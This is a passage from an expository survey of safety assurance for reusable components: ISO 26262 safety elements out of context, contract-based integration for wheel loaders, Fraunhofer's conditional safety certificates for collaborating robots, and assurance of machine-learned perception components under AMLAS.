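
*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses this difficulty, noting that a safety standard can demand techniques for finding assumptions, but the argument that those techniques find all of them remains implicit. An assurance case would require both companies to make that argument explicitly. The manufacturer would explain how it had considered the actual conditions of use, and the supplier would explain how it had considered the ways a customer might install its component. An assessor could then ask the supplier what it meant by "stationary". The proposal is sensible, but an assumption could still be missed if nobody thinks to ask about it.

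### When an assumption does not hold

The steering lock software assumes that nothing interrupts it, and few real cars would satisfy this assumption. ZVEI itself notes that programs in real systems usually run in far more complex ways. A buyer who finds such a mismatch may not have to reject the element.

The buyer may be able to show that the difference is harmless. Suppose other programs can interrupt the lock software for at most 2 milliseconds, its deadlines leave room for 20 milliseconds, and the chip prevents those programs from altering its data. That may be enough if the supplier ruled out interrupts only to guarantee the timing. But the supplier may also have had another reason, for example that the software reads the speed and the lock request in two steps, and an interrupt between them could pair an old speed with a new request. The buyer therefore needs to know why the supplier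 made the assumption. The Ariane 5 source code lacked this kind of explanation. ZVEI allows a buyer to depart from the safety manual's instructions only with a project-specific justification.

If the difference does matter, the buyer can add a safety measure. For example, if a car's speed signal meets only ASIL B, the buyer could add a second ASIL B signal from an independent source and let the lock engage only if both read zero. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. Engineers divide a requirement between redundant elements, each with a lower ASIL, which must be sufficiently independent. Two signals calculated from the same wheel sensor would not qualify, because one fault could make both read zero. The comparison between the signals would still have to meet ASIL D.

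The supplier can also change the element. An engineer at Linear Technology told Rogerson that the company sometimes added features after talking with a customer, while other customers had to use extra parts to make up for missing features. If neither company can resolve the mismatch at a reasonable cost, the element is unsuitable. For a chip, the alternative may be to start the design again, so Renesas tried to confirm its assumptions with customers at the beginning.

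Changing an element or adding a measure requires change management. Part 8 of ISO (2018) divides this into planning, a change request, an analysis of the request, a decision, and implementation and documentation. The analysis must cover the change's impact on safety by identifying which requirements, designs and tests it affects and which parts of the safety case need updating. The first edition of Part 10 also gives the example of an assessor updating an earlier assessment because a change affects the item's functional safety.

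Reuse makes this harder for the supplier. If the supplier adds a second speed input to the lock software for one carmaker, it has to find out whether the new version still suits the others. It could maintain two versions, each with its own safety case, or move every customer to the new one and ask them all to repeat their checks. Adding the measure outside the element changes only one carmaker's design, which is a good reason to prefer it even when changing the element would be technically neater.

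### Functions the buyer does not need

An element built for many customers usually does more than any one of them needs. A communications program might support five message formats in a car that uses two. The supplier has developed and tested all five to the stated ASIL and considers them part of a qualified product, but for the buyer the other three are unrequested functions that could cause a failure, as the alignment function did on Ariane 5.

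ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions in software if the buyer can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI contrasts this with aviation, where projects may have to remove the code. Removal produces a special version for one customer, which loses the benefit of having been qualified for use in many projects. ZVEI instead suggests several ways to keep unneeded code from running:

- The buyer's own software calls only the functions it needs and passes them correct values.
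- The compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, leaves out library functions that nothing calls.
- Tests record which of the element's functions actually run, to confirm that only the intended ones do.
- A monitor checks while the car is running that the program follows its expected sequence of steps.

The buyer also has to argue that the advantages of a standard product outweigh those of a version made for the project. Hardware suppliers face the same question, and Renesas lets customers disable safety mechanisms they do not want. Disabling one may invalidate the failure rate in the manual, so the buyer has to recalculate it.

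### Which rules are binding

The most detailed official description of the SEooC procedure, clause 9 of Part 10, is only guidance. ISO describes Part 10 as informative, and if it conflicts with another part, the other part applies. A company that claims to comply with ISO 26262 must meet every requirement in the binding parts, unless it has shown that the requirement does not apply or has justified the exception and had the justification evaluated. Notes and examples in those parts are also only guidance.

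| Place in the 2018 edition | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2, clause 6 | Managing safety in a project, including adapting the standard's safety activities to it | Contains binding requirements |
| Part 6, clause 10 | Integrating software, including the deactivation of unneeded functions | Contains binding requirements |
| Part 8, clause 5 | Dividing safety work between customer and supplier | Contains binding requirements |
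| Part 8, clause 8 | Managing changes | Contains binding requirements |
| Part 10, clause 9 | Developing an SEooC, with three examples | Guidance only |

An SEooC supplier has no item to start from, so it adapts the usual sequence of activities. It may depart from the examples in Part 10, but it and its customers must still meet the requirements in the rest of the standard. A buyer cannot justify skipping the assumptions of use on the grounds that Part 10 is informative, because the supplier's safety case depends on those assumptions.

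ISO 26262 is not law, and ZVEI explained in 2020 that no EU or United Nations vehicle regulation required it for approval of a new model. But most contracts with electronics suppliers required it, and under German product liability law a carmaker could have to pay compensation if it could not prove it had used state-of-the-art methods to develop its product. Courts would decide whether those methods included ISO 26262. ZVEI advised companies to assume that they did, and added that compliance might not be enough to make a product safe.

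### What practitioners found difficult

Companies struggled with the idea at first. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012) appeared in April 2012, four months before ISO published the first edition of Part 10, and examined how the method would work in a normal automotive supply chain. It concluded that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to decide which company is responsible for what. It proposed extensions to the method and demonstrated them on generic software for controlling an electric motor of the kind used in power steering.

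By the time of Rogerson's interviews, chip companies had mostly learned what the standard expected of them, though they still had to negotiate the division of work. Neil Stroud of Arm, which designs processors for other companies' chips, said that companies had often failed to discuss who would do what, which had caused problems. Companies now recorded this in a written agreement. The engineer from Linear Technology thought the assumptions would never be completely right, because every vehicle is different and customers change their plans during development.

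The work was also expensive. Renesas estimated that some safety requirements made a chip a fifth larger and that documentation grew by 20 to 30%. Linear Technology estimated that its overall effort rose by 30 to 40% or slightly more, although its engineer found the effect on cost less drastic than one might expect. These estimates come from people selling the products and exclude the buyers' work. A supplier can spread its costs over many customers, but each customer has to check the assumptions for itself.

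Another difficulty is justifying the assumed design of the surrounding system. *ATRIUM* (2020), a paper on making design decisions under uncertainty, notes that engineers need a preliminary architecture, a rough plan of the item's parts, before they can assign safety requirements to those parts. ISO 26262 sets no requirements for how they develop this architecture. ARP4754A, the equivalent aviation guidance, requires engineers to track the assumptions behind such design decisions. *ATRIUM* found many papers that applied ISO 26262 to examples or industrial cases, but none that explained in detail where the preliminary architecture came from. An SEooC supplier may therefore list its assumptions carefully but have no record of why it assumed that design for the car.

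Intertek, a company that tests and certifies products, says in *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) that the concept is often misunderstood, particularly how suppliers should adapt the standard's activities and whether an SEooC is suitable for use outside the car industry. A part developed for cars does not automatically meet the requirements for a factory robot, which may run all day beside workers and have no driver to take over.

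Specific public examples of a buyer missing an assumption of use are hard to find. ZVEI gives no example with its warning, and Stroud did not name a project. Buyers may catch most mismatches before production, or companies may keep the ones they find confidential. The published evidence therefore supports the method's logic better than it supports any estimate of how reliably buyers carry out their part.

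### The second and third editions

ISO published most of the first edition in November 2011, including the vocabulary (ISO, 2011, since withdrawn), and Part 10 in August 2012. The first edition covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition, from December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, gave more guidance on analysing how one failure can lead to others, and introduced Part 11 for semiconductor companies. The guidance on SEooCs stayed in Clause 9 of Part 10.

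The 2018 edition was still current in December 2026. ISO confirmed Part 6, on software, in 2024 but has marked it for revision (ISO, 2018). Work on the third edition is well advanced. Comments on a second working draft of Part 10 closed in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). On 14 October, ISO opened a 12-week ballot, running into early January 2027, on the draft international standard for Part 10 (ISO, 2026). The draft still describes Part 10 as informative. A ballot on Part 8, which contains the rules on change management, opened the same day (ISO, 2026).

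UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from a safety certification company, expected the new edition to be published in 2027 at the earliest. In July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from a training firm, predicted the second quarter of 2028. But Omnex also expected the draft international standard at the end of 2027, and the ballots on Parts 8 and 10 began about a year before that, so its publication date may also be too late.

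One question for the third edition of ISO 26262 is how to treat useful software that was not originally developed under the standard. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gives the example of Linux, the open-source operating system. A supplier cannot turn such software into an SEooC just by writing a manual, because the code was not developed against assumed safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8926 (ISO, 2024) provides a different route. Engineers work out criteria for using the existing software in a safety-related role, including whether they need external mechanisms to detect and control its failures. HORIBA MIRA asks how the committee should incorporate this document into the third edition. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components.

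Carmakers and their suppliers can also choose an operating system designed for safety from the start. *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the self-driving company Momenta and the chipmaker XHeart are building their platform on BlackBerry QNX's safety-focused operating system. Every program on such a platform relies on the operating system for memory and processor time, so a missed assumption about the operating system could affect many functions at once. A certificate for the operating system would cover its assumed requirements, but the companies that put it in a car would still have to check those requirements against the car's own and repeat the affected checks when they change the chip, the programs or the operating system.

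## 2011 to 2019: component contracts and conditional safety certificates

Repeating those checks is slow if the supplier has written its assumptions as ordinary sentences, because an engineer has to read each one and judge whether it still holds. In the 2010s, researchers in Sweden and Germany tried to write assumptions precisely enough for a program to check many of them. The Swedish researchers wanted to help engineers fit a ready-made component into a new machine, while the German researchers wanted machines from different manufacturers to check each other's assumptions when connected and during operation.

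### Strong and weak contracts

Both groups relied on component contracts, which pair an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about how the component behaves if the assumption holds. These contracts describe the component itself, unlike the safety case contracts used in avionics, which link one argument to another. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) gives the example of a component with two inputs. The assumption is that both inputs are always positive and never differ by more than 0.1, and the guarantee is that the output is always valid.

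Some of a reusable component's behaviour depends on the machine it is used in, so Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contract in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. A strong contract, written ⟨A, G⟩, has an assumption A that must hold in every machine that uses the component, so the component always guarantees G. A weak contract, ⟨B, H⟩, has an assumption B that need not hold in every machine, and the component guarantees H only in machines that satisfy B and all the strong assumptions.

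Sljivo's thesis defines this in terms of sets. Let E be the set of all the ways the component's surroundings can behave, and ⟦A⟧ the set of behaviours that assumption A allows. The component may be used in those surroundings only if

E ⊆ ⟦A⟧ for every strong contract ⟨A, G⟩.

For each weak contract, at least one permitted environment must satisfy its assumption. This rule excludes contracts that nobody could use. For example, if a strong contract required a speed limit of 20 km/h or less, a weak contract that assumed a limit of 30 km/h would be useless.

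When engineers put the component into a machine, they keep all the strong contracts and only those weak contracts whose assumptions hold there. Sljivo also describes keeping every weak contract by rewriting it as "if B, then H", which requires nothing of the machine. A program can then check the whole set, but the result does not show which guarantees the machine gets, so engineers still have to find out which assumptions hold.

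### One component for two wheel loaders

Šljivo and colleagues tried this on Lifting Arm Automatic Positioning (LAAP), a component for wheel loaders, which are construction machines that lift material in a bucket on a moving arm. They based it on a demonstrator from Volvo Construction Equipment. When the driver presses a button, LAAP moves the arm to a recorded position by controlling the flow of hydraulic oil. If the driver moves the control lever, the arm returns to manual control.

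The researchers developed LAAP as a safety element out of context, so they had to assume what could go wrong in a vehicle they had not yet specified. They considered two hazards. The first was unintended movement of the arm, which could injure a bystander or cause a traffic accident. The second was a hydraulic pipe leaking a fine mist of oil, which might catch fire on a hot surface. A leak might also prevent the arm from reaching its recorded position, and LAAP would then make the leak worse by continuing to drive the arm.

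From these hazards they derived six software safety requirements (SWSRs). "Switch off" here means that LAAP becomes inactive and commands zero oil flow.

| Assumed requirement | ASIL | Contracts that support it |
|---|---|---|
| SWSR1: switch off at high speed | B | LAAP-1 |
| SWSR2: stop the arm within ±0.04 radians of the right position | B | LAAP-4, LAAP-6 |
| SWSR3: switch off if an input is wrong | B | LAAP-2 |
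| SWSR4: switch off if the movement takes longer than the arm's maximum raise time | A | LAAP-3 |
| SWSR5: never start inadvertently | B | LAAP-5 |
| SWSR6: switch off while the driver is moving the arm manually | B | LAAP-2, LAAP-5 |

They then used LAAP in two machines. The large loader works only on closed construction sites, moves slowly and does jobs that need little precision. Its arm, fully loaded, takes about 10 seconds to rise from the lowest position to the highest. The small loader often works outside construction sites, for instance in public services, and usually needs more precision. Its arm makes the same movement in about 5 seconds.

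### The stopping tolerance

The limit of ±0.04 radians in SWSR2 is about 2.3 degrees, which would allow an error of about 12 centimetres in either direction at the end of a three-metre arm. LAAP cannot meet this limit alone, because the arm's final position also depends on its angle sensor and hydraulics.

LAAP-6 is the weak contract that divides the permitted error among them:

| Source of error | Largest error allowed (radians) |
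|---|---|
| Angle sensor | 0.02 |
| Hydraulics | 0.01 |
| Recorded position | 0 |
| LAAP's own flow command | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.04 |

The first three are assumptions about the machine. The fourth is LAAP's own share. The developers can only set it as a target before they build the component, and they replace the target with the measured figure afterwards. If the finished software were accurate only to 0.02 radians, the total could reach 0.05 and the contract would no longer support SWSR2. A carmaker or loader manufacturer could then look for a sensor accurate to 0.01 radians, and the supplier would have to write a new contract with that stricter assumption.

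Achieving the zero for the recorded position also takes work. If the driver can choose the position, the machine has to store it, and a memory fault could change the stored number. The small loader uses an error-detecting code to reveal such changes.

### Speed limits and timers

Two of the strong contracts contain settings that each manufacturer must choose. LAAP-1 assumes a speed limit between 0 and 20 km/h and guarantees that LAAP is off whenever the vehicle exceeds that limit. The contract allows both the 20 km/h limit the researchers set for the large loader and the 10 km/h limit they set for the small one, whose arm moves faster and which works in less controlled places.

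LAAP-3 describes a timer that switches LAAP off if a movement takes too long, which may be a sign of a leak. The contract assumes a timer setting between the arm's raise time and 1.2 times the raise time:

- Large loader: 10 to 1.2 × 10, or 10 to 12 seconds.
- Small loader: 5 to 1.2 × 5, or 5 to 6 seconds.

No single timer setting suits both machines. If an engineer copied the large loader's 11-second timer to the small one, LAAP could keep driving a leaking arm for almost twice as long as the contract allows. A 5.5-second timer in the large loader would interrupt a normal lift halfway. A program can catch either mistake by comparing two numbers, provided someone has entered the right raise time for each machine.

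### Which contracts hold in each machine

| Contract | What it assumes about the machine | Large loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAAP-1 (strong) | The speed limit is no higher than 20 km/h | Holds | Holds |
| LAAP-2 (strong) | The input signals are within stated ranges | Holds | Holds |
| LAAP-3 (strong) | The timer setting suits the raise time | Holds | Holds |
| LAAP-4 (weak) | The angle and recorded position are never wrong | Fails | Fails |
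| LAAP-5 (weak) | The machine never sends a false start signal or misses a lever movement | Holds | Holds |
| LAAP-6 (weak) | The sensor, hydraulics and recorded position meet their error limits | Fails | Holds |

LAAP-4 fails in the large loader because nobody has ensured that the sensor data and recorded position are correct. It fails in the small loader because meeting it would cost too much. The small loader does not need LAAP-4, since LAAP-6 fully supports SWSR2 there.

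In the large loader, LAAP-6 fails too, because the hydraulics are not accurate enough, which leaves SWSR2 with no support. Šljivo and colleagues accept this because an inaccurate stop is not hazardous on a closed site where the work needs little precision. They reclassify SWSR2 as quality management, so it no longer counts as a safety requirement.

This decision is reasonable, but it depends on a condition that appears in none of the six contracts. If the owner sold the large loader to a company that used it beside a public road, every contract check would still give the same result. An engineer would have to go back to the hazard analysis to find that the missing guarantee now mattered.

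The researchers also leave SWSR4, the limit on movement time, out of the large loader's safety argument without explaining why. They had described a hydraulic leak as a danger to the driver in all the operating situations they considered, and the large loader still has a driver when it works on a closed site. LAAP-3 is a strong contract, so the large loader must have the timer anyway and may be no less safe for the omission. But its argument does not connect the timer to a requirement, so a later engineer might conclude that the timer has no safety purpose. The 2018 thesis repeats the omission.

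### What a contract check can miss

Šljivo and colleagues distinguish three reasons a check might fail. Two contracts may contradict each other, in which case someone has to correct them or replace the component. The machine may not satisfy an assumption, so engineers have to change the machine or the component, or add software between them to convert the signals. Or a contract may lack an assumption. For example, one component's contract may state the compiler settings on which its timing depends, while a related component's contract does not mention them.

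A check can also succeed when it should not. LAAP-2 assumes, among other things, that the ground speed signal is between 0 and 200 km/h, and guarantees that LAAP will switch off if the signal is outside that range. But a guarantee applies only while the assumption holds, so taken literally, the contract guarantees nothing about a signal of 300 km/h, the kind of error SWSR3 is about. The researchers probably meant the range only to describe a valid signal. Moving it out of the assumption would solve the problem, but a program that looks for contradictions would not detect the problem.

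Because of such gaps, Sljivo separates the claim that a contract's assumptions hold from the claim that the contract is complete enough, meaning that it is acceptably unlikely to lack a property whose absence would make it invalid. Formal checks can support the claim about assumptions, but support for completeness has to come mainly from other sources, such as test results or an analysis of how the component fails.

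### Generating the argument afterwards

The supplier delivers LAAP with its contracts and the evidence for each, and a program generates a safety argument once the engineers know which contracts hold. Šljivo and colleagues decided against having the supplier write a finished argument because parts of it would be irrelevant to some machines. For example, a section on stopping accuracy would not belong in the large loader's safety case, and its evidence would depend on hydraulics that the loader does not have.

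Under the method in the thesis, the program creates a claim for each relevant contract, stating that the contract holds with sufficient confidence. It then adds the support:

1. For each assumption, it adds a claim that the assumption holds and a reference to the contract of whichever component guarantees it. For LAAP-6, one reference leads to the angle sensor.
2. It adds a claim that the contract is complete enough and attaches the supplier's evidence, such as unit tests.
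3. If the component consists of smaller ones, it adds a claim that their contracts together support this one.

The researchers record the ASIL with the evidence instead of the contract, because the same contract could have stronger or weaker evidence behind it.

The two loaders have the same argument for the strong contracts. The small loader's argument covers all six requirements, while the large loader's covers SWSR1, SWSR3, SWSR5 and SWSR6. The process is only partly automatic because engineers still have to match the requirements the supplier assumed with those of the actual machine.

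Sljivo acknowledges the worry that automation reduces critical thinking about safety, but replies that the thinking has moved to the engineer who writes the contracts and explains the evidence, and that a safety engineer still reviews the result. This is a fair description of the work, but the review is harder if the argument shows only the requirements that were kept. Someone who read only the large loader's argument would see four well-supported requirements and not know that there had been six. The program could list every discarded requirement with the reason, which would have made the missing explanation for SWSR4 obvious.

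The study shows that the method can produce different arguments for different machines from the same material. It is weaker evidence that suppliers can predict what those machines will need, because the researchers specified both loaders themselves while making assumptions about them. The thesis notes that in practice the assumptions might not match.

### Certificates with conditions

The wheel loader method still needs an engineer to bring the parts together. There may be no such engineer when a farmer connects a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another and lets the baler control the tractor's speed and steering. Each company can show that its own machine is safe, but the two cannot test every combination farmers might use.

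Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for such cases. *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) sets out how to write them, convert them into a form machines can use, and evaluate them during operation. A ConSert lists several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. According to *WAP* (2021), safety experts or an authorised body should issue a ConSert, like an ordinary certificate, only after a strict manual check of the safety argument. The machines later determine which of the approved guarantees currently apply, but do not create new ones.

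Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, divides the conditions into two kinds. A demand is what another system must guarantee. Runtime evidence is either something the system finds out for itself during operation, such as a sensor reading, or a fact that a person confirms on site. A tree of "and" and "or" gates connects these conditions to the guarantee.

Engineers derive the tree from an ordinary safety argument, whose top claim becomes the guarantee. They add a demand where the argument relies on another system, and runtime evidence where it relies on a fact that can be known only once the system is running. They use an "and" gate where the argument needs every supporting claim and an "or" gate where one is enough.

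One example is a guarantee by a laser scanner that the area far from a robot is free of people:

(the far zone is empty **or** the detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m/s) **and** a health and safety engineer has approved the installation

If the scanner has no reading for the object's speed, the program treats that condition as false, which is the safer choice. The figure of 2 m/s is harder to justify, because Fraunhofer's timing calculation for the scanner assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s. The tree could therefore accept someone moving faster than the calculation allows. The example is only an illustration, but a program would evaluate a real tree with this fault without reporting an error.

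### Matching guarantees to demands

A guarantee can satisfy a demand only if both concern the same type of service and the same quantity. For quantities with a range of values, the engineer also has to specify which range must contain the other.

Suppose a robot needs at least 0.4 seconds of warning before a person can reach it. Its demand is the range from 0 to 0.4 seconds, and a scanner that guarantees 0 to 0.5 seconds is acceptable because its range contains the demanded range. For an upper limit, the demanded range must contain the guaranteed range instead. If the robot needs messages to arrive within 5 milliseconds, a network that guarantees 0 to 3 milliseconds is acceptable and one that guarantees 0 to 10 is not.

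Choosing the wrong rule would make the program accept the slow network. A sample certificate in *Overture* appears to contain this mistake. It demands a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds but specifies that the guaranteed range must contain the demanded one. The software also tracks units, so it can prevent confusion between metres and millimetres, but it cannot determine whether a higher value is better or worse.

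The manufacturers also need a common vocabulary, which Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations or similar bodies to define. Without one, two incompatible machines could match because their makers meant different things by "stationary", as in the steering lock example.

The matching happens at composition time, when someone first connects the systems or changes how they are connected. A program starts with systems that have no demands, then adds the systems that depend on them. It rejects a system if nothing available can satisfy one of its demands. The user has to choose a workable order for adding the systems, because the program does not determine one.

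A successful match means that the systems can cooperate safely in principle. During evaluation time, which lasts as long as they operate, the systems check whether they can do so at a given moment. Each has a monitor that collects runtime evidence and the current guarantees of other systems, works out its system's guarantees and sends them on.

### A robot that shares its workspace

Fraunhofer's main example is a robot arm that picks parts out of boxes while people bring and remove the boxes. The robot can work faster if it has more warning that someone is approaching. Four certificates form a chain. The laser scanner guarantees a certain warning time to the workspace, the workspace passes on a shorter warning time to the robot arm, and the arm guarantees a certain speed to the picking application.

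The arm's demand depends on how long the arm takes to stop. Engineers calculate a separate stopping time for each speed setting, based on the arm's speed, load and height and the delay in its electronics. A health and safety engineer must also confirm on site that the settings are correct.

The scanner uses up part of the warning time itself. Fraunhofer IESE calculates its response time as

t₀ = (tₛ + tᵢ) × n + tₚ

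where tₛ is the time for one scan, tᵢ is a small allowance for interference, n is the number of scans needed to confirm a detection, and tₚ is the processing time. The smallest useful depth for the scanner's detection zone, in millimetres, is

S = 1600 × t₀ + T + Z + C

The first term is the distance a person covers at 1,600 mm per second before the scanner responds. T is the scanner's measurement tolerance, and Z is an allowance for reflections. C allows for someone reaching forward without being detected and equals 1200 − 0.4 × H, where H is the scanner's height in millimetres.

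With a scan time of 30 milliseconds, two scans, no interference allowance and 35 milliseconds of processing, the response time is 30 × 2 + 35 = 95 milliseconds. A person covers 152 mm in that time. With an illustrative tolerance of 100 mm, no allowance for reflections and a scanner 300 mm above the floor, C is 1,080 mm and S is 152 + 100 + 1,080 = 1,332 mm.

A zone of exactly that depth gives the robot no warning at all, because a person could already be within reach by the time the scanner reported them. Every additional 1,600 mm gives one second. Suppose the factory has an inner zone of 2,132 mm and an outer zone of 2,932 mm, the workspace deducts 0.05 seconds for network delays, and the robot needs 0.4 seconds of warning at low speed and 0.8 at full speed:

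| Situation | Scanner's guarantee | After network delays | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zones are empty | 1.0 s | 0.95 s | Run at full speed |
| Someone is in the outer zone only | 0.5 s | 0.45 s | Run at low speed |
| Someone is in the inner zone | None | None | Stop |
| The room has space only for a 1,332 mm zone | 0 s | None | Never start |
| Nobody has approved the installation | None | None | Never start |

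In the cramped room, the program can reject the arrangement at composition time, before anyone turns the robot on. The factory could then move the scanner, build a fence or use a robot that stops faster.

Other settings affect the result less obviously. For example, a factory might require 16 scans instead of two to confirm a detection, so that dust doesn't cause unnecessary stops. S would then rise to 2,004 mm, and the robot would have only 0.53 seconds after network delays even with both zones empty, so it could never run at full speed.

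The monitor can add its own delay, because it filters out isolated errors by taking a majority of recent readings. If it takes a reading every tenth of a second and uses the last three, it may need up to 0.2 seconds to react to someone entering a zone. Deducting this from the original figures would leave 0.75 seconds with both zones empty and 0.25 seconds with someone in the outer zone. The robot could then run only at low speed, and only with both zones empty. The engineers therefore have to include the certificate software in their timing analysis.

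### Use outside demonstrations

The robot example comes from a real demonstrator, but Fraunhofer IESE warns readers not to treat the example's risk assessment as complete or correct. The sample application runs on a version of the Robot Operating System that is unsuitable for safety-critical use. Engineers can review the generated program by hand, which has about ten lines for each element of a certificate plus 150 lines of fixed code. When the introduction appeared in 2022, engineers could not yet validate the step that turns this program into machine code.

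In their practical experience report *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) generated monitors automatically and tried them on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. Fraunhofer worked with Hitachi on mobile warehouse robots, combining ConSerts with continuous risk assessment. The robots could travel faster on average than with conventional safety mechanisms, which must always allow for the worst case. Fraunhofer IESE evaluated the system in a simulation.

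Fraunhofer IESE sells the method to industry as a service, and the method's developers have reported industrial applications that involved independent certification bodies, without naming the products. The service page, *ConSerts*, also recommends using the certificates during development for products with many variants. This use is more modest and closer to the wheel loader method, because engineers can inspect each result before the product goes into service. The detailed public evidence still comes mostly from demonstrations and simulation, and it does not show how often the method would miss a dangerous combination in ordinary use.

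Other researchers wanted machines to rebuild the whole safety argument after a change, instead of choosing among guarantees approved in advance. Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022), in *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, judged that no satisfactory way yet existed to write safety cases for this purpose. They proposed preparing a safety case module for each service a system might use, such as measuring distance or detecting obstacles, and having a program assemble the modules to match each new arrangement. They illustrated the idea with two robots in a factory. The method depends on the argument for each basic service staying valid when the services are rearranged, so engineers would still have to establish beforehand how each one behaves.

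## From 2017: out-of-context assurance for machine-learned components

A supplier who builds an ordinary component without a particular vehicle in mind still knows what the component does, but the supplier of a machine-learned component knows less, because nobody writes the rule it follows. To build a pedestrian detector, for instance, engineers collect photographs, label the people in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the labels.

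### What ISO 26262 takes for granted

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where machine learning conflicts with the car industry's safety standard. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely, refine the specification step by step into code, and check each step against the one before. A safety argument can then trace the code's behaviour back to the hazards it is supposed to control.

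A set of training photographs cannot replace the specification, because the set is always incomplete and may include very few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Checking the network against the photographs it was trained to fit proves little.

Collecting more photographs would not fully solve this. Salay and colleagues cite Spanfelner and others, who doubted that anyone could completely specify how to recognise a pedestrian. People seem to learn such categories partly from rules and partly from examples. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that some functions may require machine learning, and that the standard should accept partial specifications for them. For example, if no pedestrian is 9 feet tall, the software can reject any pedestrian detection of that height.

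They also made recommendations on four other subjects:

- ISO 26262 defined hazards as the result of malfunctions. A driver may stop paying attention because a steering assistant works so well, so they wanted a broader definition.
- Engineers should use tools designed to find faults specific to machine learning, such as errors in the training data.
- The standard should not encourage "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate components to analyse, and any structure inside the network may change when engineers retrain it.
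- The standard should describe the purpose of each required technique. About 40% of its 34 techniques for individual software units made no sense for a trained network. One example is the rule against using the same variable name twice.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of the standard's checking a team would lose. For each ASIL *a*, they calculated

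S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where C(m) is 1 if the team can still use method *m* and 0 if it cannot. R(m, a) is 2 for a method the standard highly recommends at that ASIL and 1 for one it merely recommends. These are the averages over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
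| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural pedestrian detector usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination, but its score can hardly be higher than the lower figure in each column, which leaves about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the tests. The scores count methods and do not measure how many dangerous faults each would find. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, make a similar criticism of the earlier analysis. They propose assigning each machine-learning task to a document the standard already requires. A team would learn where to record its requirements for training data, but not what results would be good enough.

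### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York responded with a new set of safety case patterns in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each with a pattern and a list of the documents, data and test results a team needs to fill in the pattern. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers.

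Many of the guidance's examples concern a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car:

| Stage | Example for the detector | What the team can prepare before training | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions | The whole stage | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them within 5 pixels, in any pose and in a stated range of light | The requirements, and a review or simulation to validate them | Support for the claim that the model meets them |
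| 3. Data | Photographs from a realistic camera position, at all times of day | The data requirements, three sets of data and checks on each | Nothing, unless later tests reveal a gap |
| 4. Learning | Choose a type of network, train several candidates and select one | A provisional choice of network | The model, the record of its development and the developers' test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on difficult photographs its developers have never seen | The photographs and the pass mark | The results |
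| 6. Deployment | Run the detector in the car and return control to the driver if it gets too dark | The test scenarios and the assumptions to monitor | The errors to expect and the results of tests in the car |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. The paper counts 34 items in the AMLAS process. Six are blank argument patterns and six are the arguments that teams make from them. A team could prepare 15 of the other 22 before training, but not the remaining seven, which include the model and all the evidence of how it behaves.

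The pattern for the first stage contains an explicit assumption that someone has correctly worked out what the car needs from the detector, and the car's own safety case has to support that assumption. York's earlier software patterns contained a similar assumption about hazards.

In the second stage, engineers translate a requirement about people into one stated in pixels and percentages, and they may not notice if the translation is poor. Suppose 70 of 1,000 test photographs contain a pedestrian. A detector that never reports anyone would be right about the other 930, an accuracy of 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for this kind of reason. A team that set the pass mark before training would also have to set the largest acceptable share of missed pedestrians.

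In the third stage, the team produces separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification, and checks whether the data cover the conditions the model will meet. One example has 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few projects could photograph them all, so under AMLAS the team identifies the gaps and explains why they are acceptable.

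The people who collect the verification data look for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, such as a combination of fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. They keep the data from the developers, who might otherwise fix those particular failures without making the model more reliable in general. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests, but they may cover a narrower property. For example, a proof that tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph do not alter the model's answer is little evidence of how the model performs in rain.

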